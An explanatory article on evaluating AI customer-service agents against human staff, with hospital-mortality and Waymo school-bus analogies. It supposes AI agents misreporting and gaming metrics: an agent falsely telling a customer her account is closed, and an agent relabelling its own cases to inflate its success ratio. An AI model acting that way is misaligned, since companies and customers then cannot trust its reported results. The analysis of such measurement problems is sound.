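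In the agency's defense, a metric for time spent on hold may reasonably exclude callback waits, since a person waiting for a callback can put the phone down and do something else. The Social Security Administration's press release *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) quotes the audit's conclusion that the published metrics "were accurate" and that telephone service improved. All four measures in the table did fall between the start and the end of the year. But the press release describes the speed of answer as "the average wait time", which it was not for most callers who reached an employee. The agency had also stopped publishing hold and callback times that summer. According to Nextgov, Commissioner Frank Bisignano told lawmakers that the agency had changed its metrics to avoid discouraging people from calling.

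About 25 million calls ended without any service and are not counted in any of the agency's wait times. Some callers hung up, some heard a message that all lines were busy, and others never received the callback they had asked for. The agency cancels any callbacks its staff have not made by the end of the day. Warren had also asked for the median wait, but the agency did not have it.

The resolution figure also leaves out calls handled by automation. In the survey after the call, which only callers who speak to an employee can take, 87% of those who answered the question said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. Automation handled another 35 million calls, partly through a chatbot that answers 74 common questions, and the agency collects feedback on those calls only through a general form on its website.

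The omission affects the agency's largest claimed improvement, a 65% rise in callers served, from about 41 million to 68 million. By the audit's figures, calls handled by automation rose by about 31 million over the same period, more than the whole increase, so the number of callers who reached an employee must have fallen by several million. The comparison is rough, because the 2024 figures come from an older phone system that the auditors did not check, and until April 2025 the agency counted every menu choice in an automated call as a separate call. Still, nearly all of the increase seems to have come from automated calls, and nobody asked those callers whether the call had helped.

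The agency has since reported much shorter waits. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes for the 2026 fiscal year, with automation handling 40% of calls, and the Social Security Administration (2026) reported an average of just 0.6 minutes for July. An average that low may mean that most callers now get straight through, so that callbacks hardly distort it any more, or it may include many callbacks counted as zero. ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) reports that critics say temporary staff transfers have moved the bottlenecks elsewhere, which Bisignano dismisses. Telephone metrics can't settle that dispute, because some of the transferred employees came from the agency's local offices, where those metrics don't measure delays.

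### Who gets the credit after a handover

If the customer with the unknown account insists on speaking to a person, the company has to decide whether the case counts as the agent's or the employee's. Many systems assign a case to whoever closes it. The agent's failure then disappears from its record, and the employee takes over late, with a customer who is already annoyed.

On Taobao, the agent saved time only on the chats it finished alone. Grouping chats by who finished them would have made the agent look far better than it was, because the slow, escalated chats would have counted toward the staff's average. This would also have made the staff look slower. Wang and colleagues instead grouped chats by the label Alibaba gave them on arrival, regardless of who finished them.

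The agent can also get credit for work that a person did. Under Intercom's rules, a case may still count as Fin's resolution if an employee takes over or closes the conversation after Fin has answered without escalating it. Intercom also charges a company for handovers to staff that the company has written into Fin's procedures. A company may want such a handover when, for example, only an employee may approve a large refund. Sher's guide says that the resolution rate covers only cases solved without human involvement, so a company can't calculate that rate from the number of outcomes on its bill.

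Measuring AI and human staff together avoids disputes over credit, since each case counts once no matter who handled it. But it also makes the AI agent's own performance impossible to see, and Moore says this is true of the 55% of businesses that measure this way. Recording who started and who finished each case would avoid the disputes and still show how the agent performed, and most service software already stores the necessary time stamps.

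### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Companies also count the calls that never reach staff, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia partly based a decision to cut jobs on such a figure. According to ITPro, the bank said in July 2025 that it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs because a voice bot that sorted incoming calls had cut their number by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, said calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, complaining that the bank would not be open about its call volumes.

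On 21 August the bank reversed the decision. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) quotes the bank's statement that the initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The union said managers admitted they had not properly considered that a rise in calls would continue for several months. *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (Cyber Daily, 2025) quotes a bank spokesman who still defended the technology, saying AI was making it "easier and faster for customers to get help".

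The bank and the union may both have been right about the calls. If demand rose by 5,000 calls a week for unrelated reasons and the bot absorbed 2,000 of them, the bot worked and staff still became busier. Some callers may also have given up on the bot and rung again, so that the bank counted one avoided call and then one new one. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct, or that the bot served customers badly. Comparing how often people called back after dealing with the bot and after dealing with an employee would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

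### Satisfied customers with wrong answers

Failed cases are hardest to find when the customer believes the agent, because all the measurements look good. Suppose an agent wrongly tells a customer that it has closed her account. The chat is short, she thanks the agent, nobody has to step in, and she gives five stars. These measurements are correct, but the company takes them before she can know whether the account was closed.

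Hong and Potteiger give real examples of customers who rated the service before their problem was resolved. One customer reported that a large bag was missing from a delivery. The automated assistant could not fix this in the chat but took down the details, and the customer gave five out of five. Another asked about a free sample that had not arrived, received a case number and the promise of a response within two working days, and also gave a five. These customers were, reasonably, rating how the company had received their complaint, so the first customer's five would stay in the average even if the bag never arrived.

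Waiting longer before counting a case helps only if the harm appears within the window. A customer who learns that her refund will take ten working days has no reason to complain within 24 or 72 hours, or within the seven days that Wang and colleagues used for repeat contacts. Customers may also complain somewhere else. Intercom cancels a resolution when the customer returns to the same conversation, but a fraud victim who has heard from a debt collector is more likely to call the bank, write to a regulator or hire a lawyer. Linking such a complaint to a chat from three months earlier requires both systems to share a customer identifier.

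### Satisfaction scores inferred by a language model

Companies can now have a language model read every transcript and estimate the rating the customer would have given, which seems to solve the problem of missing replies. Hong and Potteiger used GPT-4.1 to score 8,880 chats and phone calls at the consumer-goods company. The estimates averaged 3.62 out of 5 for the contacts customers had rated and 2.91 for the rest. By the formula for non-response bias, the average over all contacts was about 2.95, so the survey sample was about 0.67 points too favourable.

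The direction of this gap is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The researchers could check the model only against customers who gave ratings, and by the model's estimates these customers were more satisfied than those who didn't. About four-fifths of the rated contacts were chats with a rating built into the chat window, while the unrated contacts also included phone calls, so part of the gap may come from differences between chats and calls. Dimension Labs, the company behind the study, sells this kind of analysis.

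For chats that customers had rated, the model's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the ratings, where 1 would mean that both put the chats in the same order. The correlation rises to 0.91 without the 83 chats, about a fifth of the total, in which the model's estimate and the customer's rating differed by two points or more. This increase is expected because removing the worst errors improves any set of predictions, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not validate the method.

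In 39 of the 83 disagreements, the model was too optimistic, and in 23 of those the assistant had written fluent, courteous messages without finishing what the customer wanted. One customer who asked where to buy a product kept receiving general guidance. The model estimated a 4, but the customer gave a 1. If the language model that checks Zendesk's resolutions makes the same mistake, it will approve the failures it is supposed to catch. The error could also distort comparisons between agents and staff, because an agent usually writes more polished messages than a busy employee.

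Potteiger, also at Dimension Labs, got weaker results in a larger test, which used the newer GPT-5.4 on 70,450 conversations from an online fundraising platform. Customers had rated 3,911 of them, and the model's predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with theirs. The predictions matched the customers' ratings 91% of the time on whether the experience was good or bad, but 91% of the ratings were good, so a program that always predicted "good" would have done as well. Of the 355 customers who gave three stars or fewer, the model identified 31% and missed about 245. About half of its low-rating predictions were correct.

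This is still better than the tone analysis that many companies use, which found about as many unhappy customers, but only 29% of the customers it flagged were unhappy. Customers gave low ratings to about 86% of the chats that the model gave the lowest score, 1, and to about 3% of those it gave the highest, 5. A company could reasonably use such scores to choose which transcripts staff read first, but not to count failures.

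Better prompts seem to help only a little. In *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), a study of written survey comments from fans, customising the prompt raised the share of estimates within one point of the actual rating from 67% to 69%. The type of text made far more difference, and the study recommends using inferred ratings to supplement surveys. Later models may read transcripts more accurately, but the transcript in the identity theft case contains a clear answer and a grateful customer. A model would need the company's account records to discover that the account is still open.

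## Comparing agents and people who handle different cases

Even if a company records every outcome correctly, comparing its agent's average with its staff's can mislead, because the two rarely handle the same cases. Companies commonly use software that reads the order record or the customer's first message, gives the agent the issues it can probably solve, and sends the rest to people. Taobao was already sorting cases before it introduced the agent. According to Wang and colleagues, a rule-based chatbot took each inquiry first, and workers received only the ones it could not resolve. Such routing is usually sensible, but the agent's average then covers mostly simple cases, while the staff's covers the rest.

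### A lead that reverses

In the invented example below, an agent and a team of people each handle 1,000 cases.

| | Agent: cases | Agent: solved | People: cases | People: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 900 | 828 (92%) | 300 | 285 (95%) |
| Complex | 100 | 50 (50%) | 700 | 560 (80%) |
| All | 1,000 | 878 (87.8%) | 1,000 | 845 (84.5%) |

The agent leads by 3.3 percentage points overall, but trails by 3 points on simple cases and by 30 on complex ones. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, which Edward Simpson described in 1951. At their own success rates, people would have solved 93.5% of the agent's cases, 9 points more than they solved of their own harder mix. The agent thus gains 9 points from routing, but loses 5.7 of them by solving a smaller share of each type of case.

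Both totals are correct, and a finance department could use them to forecast next month's unsolved cases, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a person or the agent should handle the next case. Whatever the totals are, a person has an 80% chance of solving a customer's complex problem, and the agent has a 50% chance.

### Direct and indirect standardisation

Standardisation removes the effect of case mix from a comparison, and there are two main ways to do it.

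In direct standardisation, the company picks one case mix and applies each side's success rates to it. The 2,000 cases in the example are 60% simple and 40% complex, so that is a natural choice:

agent: 0.6 × 92 + 0.4 × 50 = 75.2%

people: 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80 = 89.0%

These figures estimate how the agent and the staff would each do on the company's whole workload, which a manager needs to know before giving the agent every case. The gap between them depends on the mix of cases. It is 13.8 points with the whole workload, 5.7 points with the agent's own mix and 21.9 points with the staff's.

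The agent has a lower overall success rate at every mix because it is worse at both types of case. If the agent were better at one type and people at the other, the mix would determine which had the higher overall rate. CX Dive reported such a pattern among US banks, using data that the consultancy Bain & Company published in *When Bots Say No, Customers Don’t Let Go* (2025). On a scale of 0 to 100, customers gave digital channels between 49 and 72 for basic tasks such as transferring money, and gave people between 44 and 54. For complex issues such as disputed charges, digital channels scored 31 and 53 and people 44 and 63. These scores are only a rough guide to agents, because digital channels include more than AI agents and customers partly choose their own channel. If the agent in the example solved 97% of simple cases instead of 92%, its overall rate would be higher than people's on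 any mix with less than about 6% complex cases and lower on any other. A company that reports one standardised figure should therefore state the mix it used.

Indirect standardisation takes the agent's cases and estimates how many of them people would have solved. At the staff's rates, the expected number is 0.95 × 900 + 0.80 × 100 = 935. The agent solved 878, a ratio of 878 / 935 = 0.94. Across these 1,000 cases, the agent left 57 more customers without a solution than people would have. The ratio doesn't show how the agent would perform on a harder mix of cases.

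The indirect method also needs less data. The company must know how many cases of each type the agent received and how many it solved in total, but not its success rate for each type. The direct method gives the agent's 100 complex cases 40% of the weight, so chance affects the result more. The standard error of the agent's 75.2% is about 2 points, twice that of its raw average.

### Why the ratios cannot be ranked

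Suppose a second company uses the same agent, with the same success rates on each type of case, alongside equally skilled staff. Its agent receives 500 simple and 500 complex cases and solves 460 + 250 = 710 of them. People would have solved 475 + 400 = 875, so the ratio is 0.81. Someone ranking the two deployments by this ratio would conclude that the first company had the better agent, although both use the same one.

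The ratios differ because each weights the case types by a different mix. They are comparable only if the mixes match or the agent's success rate is the same fraction of the staff's rate in every case type. An agent with a tail failure by definition doesn't meet the second condition, so the ratios are least comparable when rare failures are the concern.

Researchers who study hospitals know this problem well. In *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013) describe two hypothetical hospitals where 3% of urgent patients and 4% of other patients die, compared with 6% and 2% nationally. Urgent patients make up 20% of admissions at the first hospital and 80% at the second. The first gets a standardised mortality ratio of 136 and the second about 61, where 100 is the national average, so the first would look dangerous and the second excellent. Yet a patient of either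 type has the same chance of dying in both hospitals, and direct standardisation correctly gives them equal scores.

The distortion was much smaller in real Dutch data. Pouw and colleagues recalculated the ratios of 61 hospitals as if each had the average share of urgent patients. No ratio moved by more than 5.5%, and every hospital stayed in the same category (better than expected, as expected or worse than expected). When they did the same with an index of patients' other illnesses, though, one hospital's ratio rose from 95 to 123, which moved the hospital from 23rd place to 57th. The distortion grows as the mixes of cases become more different. Urgent patients made up between 38% and 76% of admissions at the Dutch hospitals, whereas routing can easily give an agent 10% complex cases and its human colleagues 70%.

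Shahian and Normand (2008) reached a similar conclusion from 4,393 heart bypass operations at 14 Massachusetts hospitals. Each hospital's patients overlapped enough with the pooled patients of the other hospitals to allow a comparison, but some pairs of hospitals had patients too different to compare directly. They describe an indirectly standardised result as a comparison between a provider's performance on its own case mix and what an average provider would achieve with the same mix.

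### Case types that one side never handles

Direct standardisation avoids the ranking problem but fails when one side has no cases of some type. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) gives an example with two hospitals, one of which admits no children and has death rates for adults and elderly patients 20% higher than the other's. Because the missing children add nothing to its total, the hospital without children has a standardised rate of 12 deaths per 100 admissions against the other's 15, and it looks 20% better. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 gives 16 against 15, which ranks the hospitals correctly but still understates the difference.

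An agent that never receives disputes would similarly score better or worse depending on how the calculation treats the missing cases. With many case types, such gaps are unavoidable. Nicholl and colleagues used over 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics for 146 English hospitals, and every hospital had some combinations with no patients.

The researchers propose grouping cases by predicted risk instead. They use a statistical model to estimate each patient's chance of dying, sort patients into about ten bands of similar risk, and compare hospitals within each band. A service company could use what it knows when a case arrives to estimate the chance that its staff would solve it, then compare the agent with staff within each band. This fills the gaps, but it can hide the agent's failures on particular kinds of case, because the bands are based on what staff find hard. Staff might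 find password resets and address changes equally easy, so both would fall in the same band even if the agent solved nearly all of the resets and hardly any of the address changes.

### What hospitals learned

Hospitals have long experience with the weaknesses of adjusted comparisons. Iezzoni's *Risk adjustment for performance measurement* cites critics who in 1864 called comparisons of hospital death rates fallacious. According to Normand and Shahian's *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* (2007), little information of this kind reached the public until the US Medicare programme released hospital outcomes in 1986. England has had adjusted ratios since 1999, and several other countries have adopted similar methods.

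England's current official indicator of hospital mortality is the ratio of deaths at each hospital trust, during a stay or within 30 days of discharge, to the number expected from national averages for similar patients. NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) covers 9.3 million discharges from 118 trusts in the year to March 2026. Deaths were higher than expected at 11 trusts, lower at 8 and within the expected range at 99. NHS England calls a high ratio a "smoke alarm" that requires investigation, not a measure of the quality of care, and says a normal or low ratio doesn't establish good care either. NHS England's *About the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* also advises against using it to rank trusts. Several problems led to this caution, and people evaluating agents can expect to face them too.

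**Incomplete risk factors.** Hospital databases record age and diagnosis but often not how severe the illness is, so two patients with the same record can face very different risks. Cases labelled "simple" can also differ in difficulty. Suppose that, before the agent arrives, people solve 97% of 900 very easy simple cases and 89% of 300 awkward ones, or 95% overall. Routing then sends the 900 very easy cases to the agent, which solves 92%, and leaves the 300 awkward ones to people. A comparison within the "simple" type is now misleading in the same way as a comparison of totals, because it puts the agent ahead by 92% to 89% even though people would have solved 97% of the agent's cases.

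A missing factor matters more in some comparisons than in others. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* cites a finding that leaving out patients' other illnesses altogether moved the ratio by more than 5 points at only 16% of English trusts. Missing factors are likely to matter more when software routes the cases, because it is meant to separate hard cases from easy ones and may use details that the evaluator's labels leave out.

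A hospital's expected deaths depend on what its staff write down. Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*, imagine two hospitals that treat identical groups of 7,000 patients, of whom 1,500 die at each. The first records every additional illness, and the second omits many of them. The unadjusted comparison is fair, but adjustment makes the second hospital look worse. Its patients appear healthier on paper, so its expected deaths fall from 1,500 to 743 and its mortality ratio rises from 100 to 202.

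Something similar seems to have happened at a trust in Shropshire, whose mortality ratio rose from 99 to 118 in a year. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, plotted observed and expected deaths separately and found that observed deaths had stayed fairly stable while expected deaths had dropped. At the hospital with the largest rise, staff had begun recording fewer diagnoses per patient, yet patients' ages had hardly changed and their stays were getting longer. The evidence favours a change in recording as the explanation, but does not rule out some decline in care.

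Those errors made hospitals look worse, but a hospital can also improve its ratio by recording more illnesses. *Developing a summary hospital mortality index* notes concerns that such ratios can be gamed. This is why NHS England publishes figures on the number of diagnoses recorded and the use of palliative care codes alongside the ratio.

An agent that labels its own cases can produce the same effect without anyone intending it. Suppose the agent in the main example labels 400 of the simple cases it solved as complex. It has solved no additional cases, but its results are now 428 of 500 simple cases (85.6%) and 450 of 500 complex ones (90%). The expected number falls from 935 to 875, the ratio rises from 0.94 to 1.00, and the agent appears to beat people by 10 points on complex cases.

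Labels that depend on how a conversation went cause a different error. If the agent takes 50 of the simple cases it failed and relabels them as complex, its success rate on simple cases rises from 92% to 97.4%, above the staff's 95%. The ratio improves slightly, to 0.95, but the directly standardised score drops from 75.2% to 71.8%, so a company could honestly report either an improvement or a decline.

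Mohammed and colleagues suggest checking whether a recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. Age and sex would stay the same, but the number of additional illnesses on file could change because it depends on who records them. For an agent, the equivalent check is whether the label would be the same if a person had taken the case. The product, the order value and the age of the account pass this check, as does the text of the customer's first message if one fixed procedure classifies it before routing. The agent's own summary of the problem and the length of the conversation fail it.

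Even when everyone records a risk factor accurately, it can carry different risks in different places. Emergency admission normally signals serious illness, but some hospitals also admit the "walking wounded" as emergencies and send them home the same day. Mohammed and colleagues studied four English hospitals and found that these same-day patients made up between 10% and 20% of emergency admissions, depending on the hospital and year. About 46 in 1,000 of them died, compared with 107 in 1,000 emergency patients who stayed longer. If risk adjustment treats all emergency admissions alike, a hospital that admits many minor emergencies gets credit for treating sicker patients than it does. Researchers call the assumption that a factor carries the same risk everywhere the constant risk fallacy.

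Previous contact is a likely example in customer service. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* raises the question of whether a readmission means the same thing at every hospital, and repeat contact may also mean different things for agents and staff. People who have to queue for an employee probably come back only when something has gone badly wrong, while people who can message an agent at any hour may come back to ask whether a refund has arrived. If staff solve 70% of returning customers' cases and the agent solves 85%, adjusting for previous contact would make the agent look good at hard cases when it was answering easy questions.

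The usual statistical check is to test for interactions, which are differences between hospitals in how a factor relates to the outcome. In the four hospitals, interactions for emergency admission were large in all three periods studied. Interactions for additional illnesses disappeared by the third period, as hospitals recorded diagnoses more fully. But a hospital that treats emergencies badly also produces an interaction, and Mohammed and colleagues say that no statistical method can separate bad care from inconsistent records.

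This difficulty is especially awkward for evaluators of agents because a tail failure is itself an interaction, meaning that the agent does much worse than people on one particular case type. If evaluators discarded every case type with a large interaction, they would discard the failure they want to find. It is better to have reviewers read a sample of the agent's and the staff's cases of that type, without knowing who handled them if possible, and check that the label covers the same kind of problem in both.

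Whether a hospital's mortality looks high or low can depend on the method used to calculate it. In Massachusetts, state officials gave four vendors identical records of 2.5 million hospital discharges and asked each to calculate adjusted mortality. Shahian, Wolf and colleagues (2010), in *Variability in the measurement of hospital-wide mortality rates*, found that 12 of 28 hospitals with higher-than-expected mortality by one method had lower-than-expected mortality by at least one of the others. The vendors also used different sets of patients, because their rules for which discharges to include kept between 28% and 95% of them. One writer, quoted in the review *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates*, joked that hospitals might calculate their mortality in several ways and publish the most flattering result.

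Agent vendors can likewise use inclusion rules to improve their reported results. If the vendor in the main example declares the 50 complex cases its agent failed "out of scope", its overall success rate rises from 87.8% to 92.4% and its success rate on complex cases rises to 100%.

Rankings can also change a lot from one period to the next. England now has a separate league table of hospital trusts, based on an average of scores across many measures, and HSJ's *Biggest climbers and fallers in trust league table* reports that six trusts moved 30 places or more in the last quarter of 2025–26. Some of that movement may reflect real change. Broad categories are steadier, but trusts still move between them. In the latest official figures, 5 of the 11 trusts with higher-than-expected deaths had also been in that category a year earlier, and 7 of the 8 with lower-than-expected deaths had been in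 theirs.

Adjustment still has some value, but a good adjusted score is weak reassurance. In 2009 Dr Foster Intelligence listed Mid Staffordshire among England's five most improved trusts at about the time the regulator was calling it "appalling", according to Straight Statistics' *The coding maze*. But the trust's ratio had been 127 in 2005–06, well above average, and it would have been right to investigate because of that figure.

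### What happens to the staff's average

Routing changes the staff's success rate even if nobody works differently. Before the agent was introduced, people in the main example would have handled all 2,000 cases and solved 89.0%. Afterwards they solve 84.5%, because most of their remaining work is complex. The staff therefore appear to have got worse since last year, and their average is now lower than the agent's. Meanwhile, the share of all customers whose problems get solved has fallen from 89.0% to 86.2%. Of these three comparisons, only the last shows the effect of the change, because it covers the same mix of cases before and after.

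Sending simple cases to the agent also raises people's average handling time. If people need 5 minutes for a simple case and 20 for a complex one, their average rises from 11 minutes to 15.5 once most of the simple cases have gone. Any bonus or staffing target based on the old average would then penalise people for how cases are routed. The agent's apparent speed advantage would also grow as it took more of the simple cases.

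Something similar happened in English hospitals. Many patients who need urgent treatment can now go home the same day, and some trusts moved these patients out of the admissions records used to calculate the mortality indicator. NHS England's *SHMI admission method contextual indicators* (2023) explains that the ratio of observed to expected deaths generally rose at those trusts. Hardly any of these patients would have died, so observed deaths stayed about the same, but expected deaths fell because each patient had added a small amount to that total. Risk adjustment did not prevent the distortion because the model had apparently overestimated the risk of death for the lowest-risk patients.

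A simulation in Telstra Health's *Examining the impact of recording same day emergency care activity* removed same day emergency care patients, 1.6% of all admissions, from the records for 2018–19. The ratio of observed to expected deaths rose at every trust, although for each measure the change moved no more than 11 of 131 trusts into a different category. But the analysts had defined the group to exclude anyone who died, so removing it could lower expected deaths but not observed ones. A company makes the same mistake of defining a group by its outcome if it counts only the cases the agent finished alone as the agent's.

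England's remedy is to record these patients consistently. NHS England's *Reporting same day emergency care activity* requires every trust to count them as admissions by April 2027. It warns that a trust's score will typically take 12 months to become comparable after the switch, because the indicator covers a rolling year. A company that changes its routing rules should expect a similar break in its trends. It can reduce the problem by saving the staff's success rates for each case type from before the change and using them as the standard, though those rates become less relevant as products and customers change.

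### Adjustment or random assignment

Adjustment can only account for recorded differences. Random assignment also accounts for unrecorded ones, because chance decides who handles each case and hard cases end up on both sides in similar proportions. Mohammed and colleagues cite research comparing randomised trials with non-randomised studies, which found that the non-randomised studies' unadjusted results agreed with the trials better, on average, than their adjusted results did.

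A company that controls its own routing can often randomise. It might send a random tenth of the cases meant for the agent to people instead, or assign workers at random, as Alibaba did on Taobao. A case that is handed over should count for the side that first received it. The results still need a breakdown by case type, as Alibaba's did.

Larger gaps take fewer cases to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point difference on simple cases, at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 1,050 cases on each side. For the 30-point difference on complex cases, it would need only about 40 on each side. If an agent that solves half of complex cases handled those 40, about 12 more customers would be left without a solution than if people handled them. That may be acceptable for late parcels if an employee reviews each case afterwards, but not for fraud victims who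 could lose their savings in the meantime.

Random assignment is also impossible when the data have already been collected, when the law or company policy requires a person to decide, or when the agent and the people work for different companies. Measuring very rare outcomes, such as serious car crashes, in a trial would take an impractical number of trips, and the self-driving car company Waymo uses an adjusted human benchmark instead.

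Where a full trial isn't possible, a little randomness can make adjustment much more reliable. If a strict rule sends every refund to the agent and every dispute to people, the company can't calculate how the agent compares with people on either type, because only one of them has handled it. Sending even 2% of refunds to people at random gives the company a current human success rate on refunds that are, on average, as hard as the agent's. The company can use that rate to calculate how many of the agent's refunds people would be expected to solve, and leave disputes out of the comparison until it finds a safe way to test the agent on them.

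## Counting failures per encounter with a rare situation

A company that wants to compare its agent with people on disputes can count the disputes each side received. Self-driving cars are harder to judge this way, because their work doesn't arrive as a list of cases. A car drives for hours through ordinary traffic and occasionally meets something unusual, such as a stopped school bus. Safety statistics usually divide failures by miles, which combines two quantities:

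failures per mile = encounters per mile × failures per encounter

An encounter is one occasion when a vehicle meets the situation. Suppose a car comes to a flooded road once in 100,000 miles and drives into the water half the time. That is one failure in 200,000 miles, or about fifteen years of driving for a typical American, so the rate per mile looks excellent. But a passenger whose car is approaching a flooded road still faces a 50% chance of being driven into the water.

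The rate per mile can also change even if the cars drive the same way. Illegal passes of school buses stop every summer because the buses stop running, and would become rarer if a company moved its cars to streets without bus routes. An evaluator needs the rate per encounter to tell whether new software has made the cars better at waiting for buses.

### Waymo's average record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities, and by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo, they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 3, compared with an expected 58), and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

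The benchmark uses police crash reports and estimated miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. If human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and Waymo does 80% of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, the benchmark is 5.2. This is indirect standardisation, with areas of a city in place of case types.

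The adjustment leaves out time of day, because Waymo lacks data on when people drive in each area. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo is being compared with present traffic, not with a careful driver. These limits barely affect the overall conclusion. Even if the benchmark for serious crashes were double what it should be, Waymo would still have had only about a tenth of the expected number.

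In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, also found independently that the cars' crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million miles. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small.

Waymo breaks its results down by city and type of crash, which is far more detail than Klarna gave for its assistant. The reduction in injury crashes is 96% at intersections but 48% for front-to-rear collisions. However, these categories only cover crashes, so they leave out a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. A company can therefore have a strong crash record even if its cars repeatedly fail in unusual situations. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because cars had entered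 closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front, close to children getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October.

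In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), investigators had a single report and no crash or injury. They concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that Atlanta's public schools had recorded six cases since May of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses. Austin's school district wrote to Waymo on 20 November that it had recorded 19 since the school year began in August, or about 1.5 a week. Five of those happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that it had improved the software, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*.

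Waymo explained the fault when it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Its cars are designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August had changed how they predicted what other road users would do, so a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as being in the way and drive on. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations related to this behaviour and no collisions in the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had already installed new software on every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

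The five violations after Waymo's letter were weak evidence that the repair had failed, because the cars involved may not have had the new software. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* dates the latest of the 19 violations to 14 November, three days before the rollout ended. However, Waymo's explanation may not cover every earlier case, because the company broadly deployed the faulty release in mid-September and Atlanta's count goes back to May.

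By January, an unfinished rollout could no longer explain new violations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, described one from the morning of 12 January in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A bus was picking up pupils on a four-lane street in Austin. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three vehicles on the bus's side of the road then passed it.

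The Waymo car sent a query to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises cars from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another vehicle passed the bus before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles, one of them Waymo's, passed the bus without a crash.

The software repair dealt with cars that wrongly decided they were blocking a bus. In this case, the car stopped and asked for help, and a person gave the wrong answer. Waymo could have tested the repair thoroughly and still missed this failure. A count of all encounters would have included it, whatever the cause. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

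Austin's total had risen to 23 violations by the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). The board later added an incident from 25 March to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo said it had finished the repair. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes NHTSA's filing.

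That majority suggests the public lists are incomplete. Atlanta and Austin had recorded 25 violations by 20 November 2025, and far fewer are publicly known from later months. Either NHTSA has later incidents that never became public, or it left out many of the earlier ones.

The repair may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The period after the repair was much longer than the autumn before it, and the fleet's weekly mileage roughly doubled by June 2026. If NHTSA's count runs through most of that year, the rate per encounter could have fallen by half and most of the incidents would still have come after the repair. The count shows that the problem continued, but measuring how much it shrank would require the number of encounters before and after the repair.

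### Violations as early signals

Waymo has repeatedly pointed out that none of these violations led to a collision, but with so few incidents, that is only mildly reassuring. Even if one illegal pass in twenty ended with a car hitting a child, the chance of no collision in 25 passes would be better than one in four.

Violations are useful to track because they happen often enough to count long before anyone is hurt. Waymo's engineers noticed a higher rate of violations in October 2025, within weeks of the faulty release reaching most of the fleet, and found the cause that month. If they had tracked only injuries, they would have had nothing to investigate. The equivalent for a refund agent might be a payment to the wrong account that an employee cancels before the money leaves.

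A count of violations is still an imperfect measure of danger. In the earliest case Waymo linked to the fault, a car slowed to 5 mph, then moved off before the stop arm retracted. In one Austin case, a car set off while a student was crossing the street. Waymo also argues in its recall report that its pedestrian sensors kept working while cars passed buses, so an illegal pass by one of its cars may be less dangerous than one by a driver looking at a phone. That is plausible, and Waymo could support it by publishing how close each car came to the nearest child and how fast it was going.

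### Comparing the cars with human drivers

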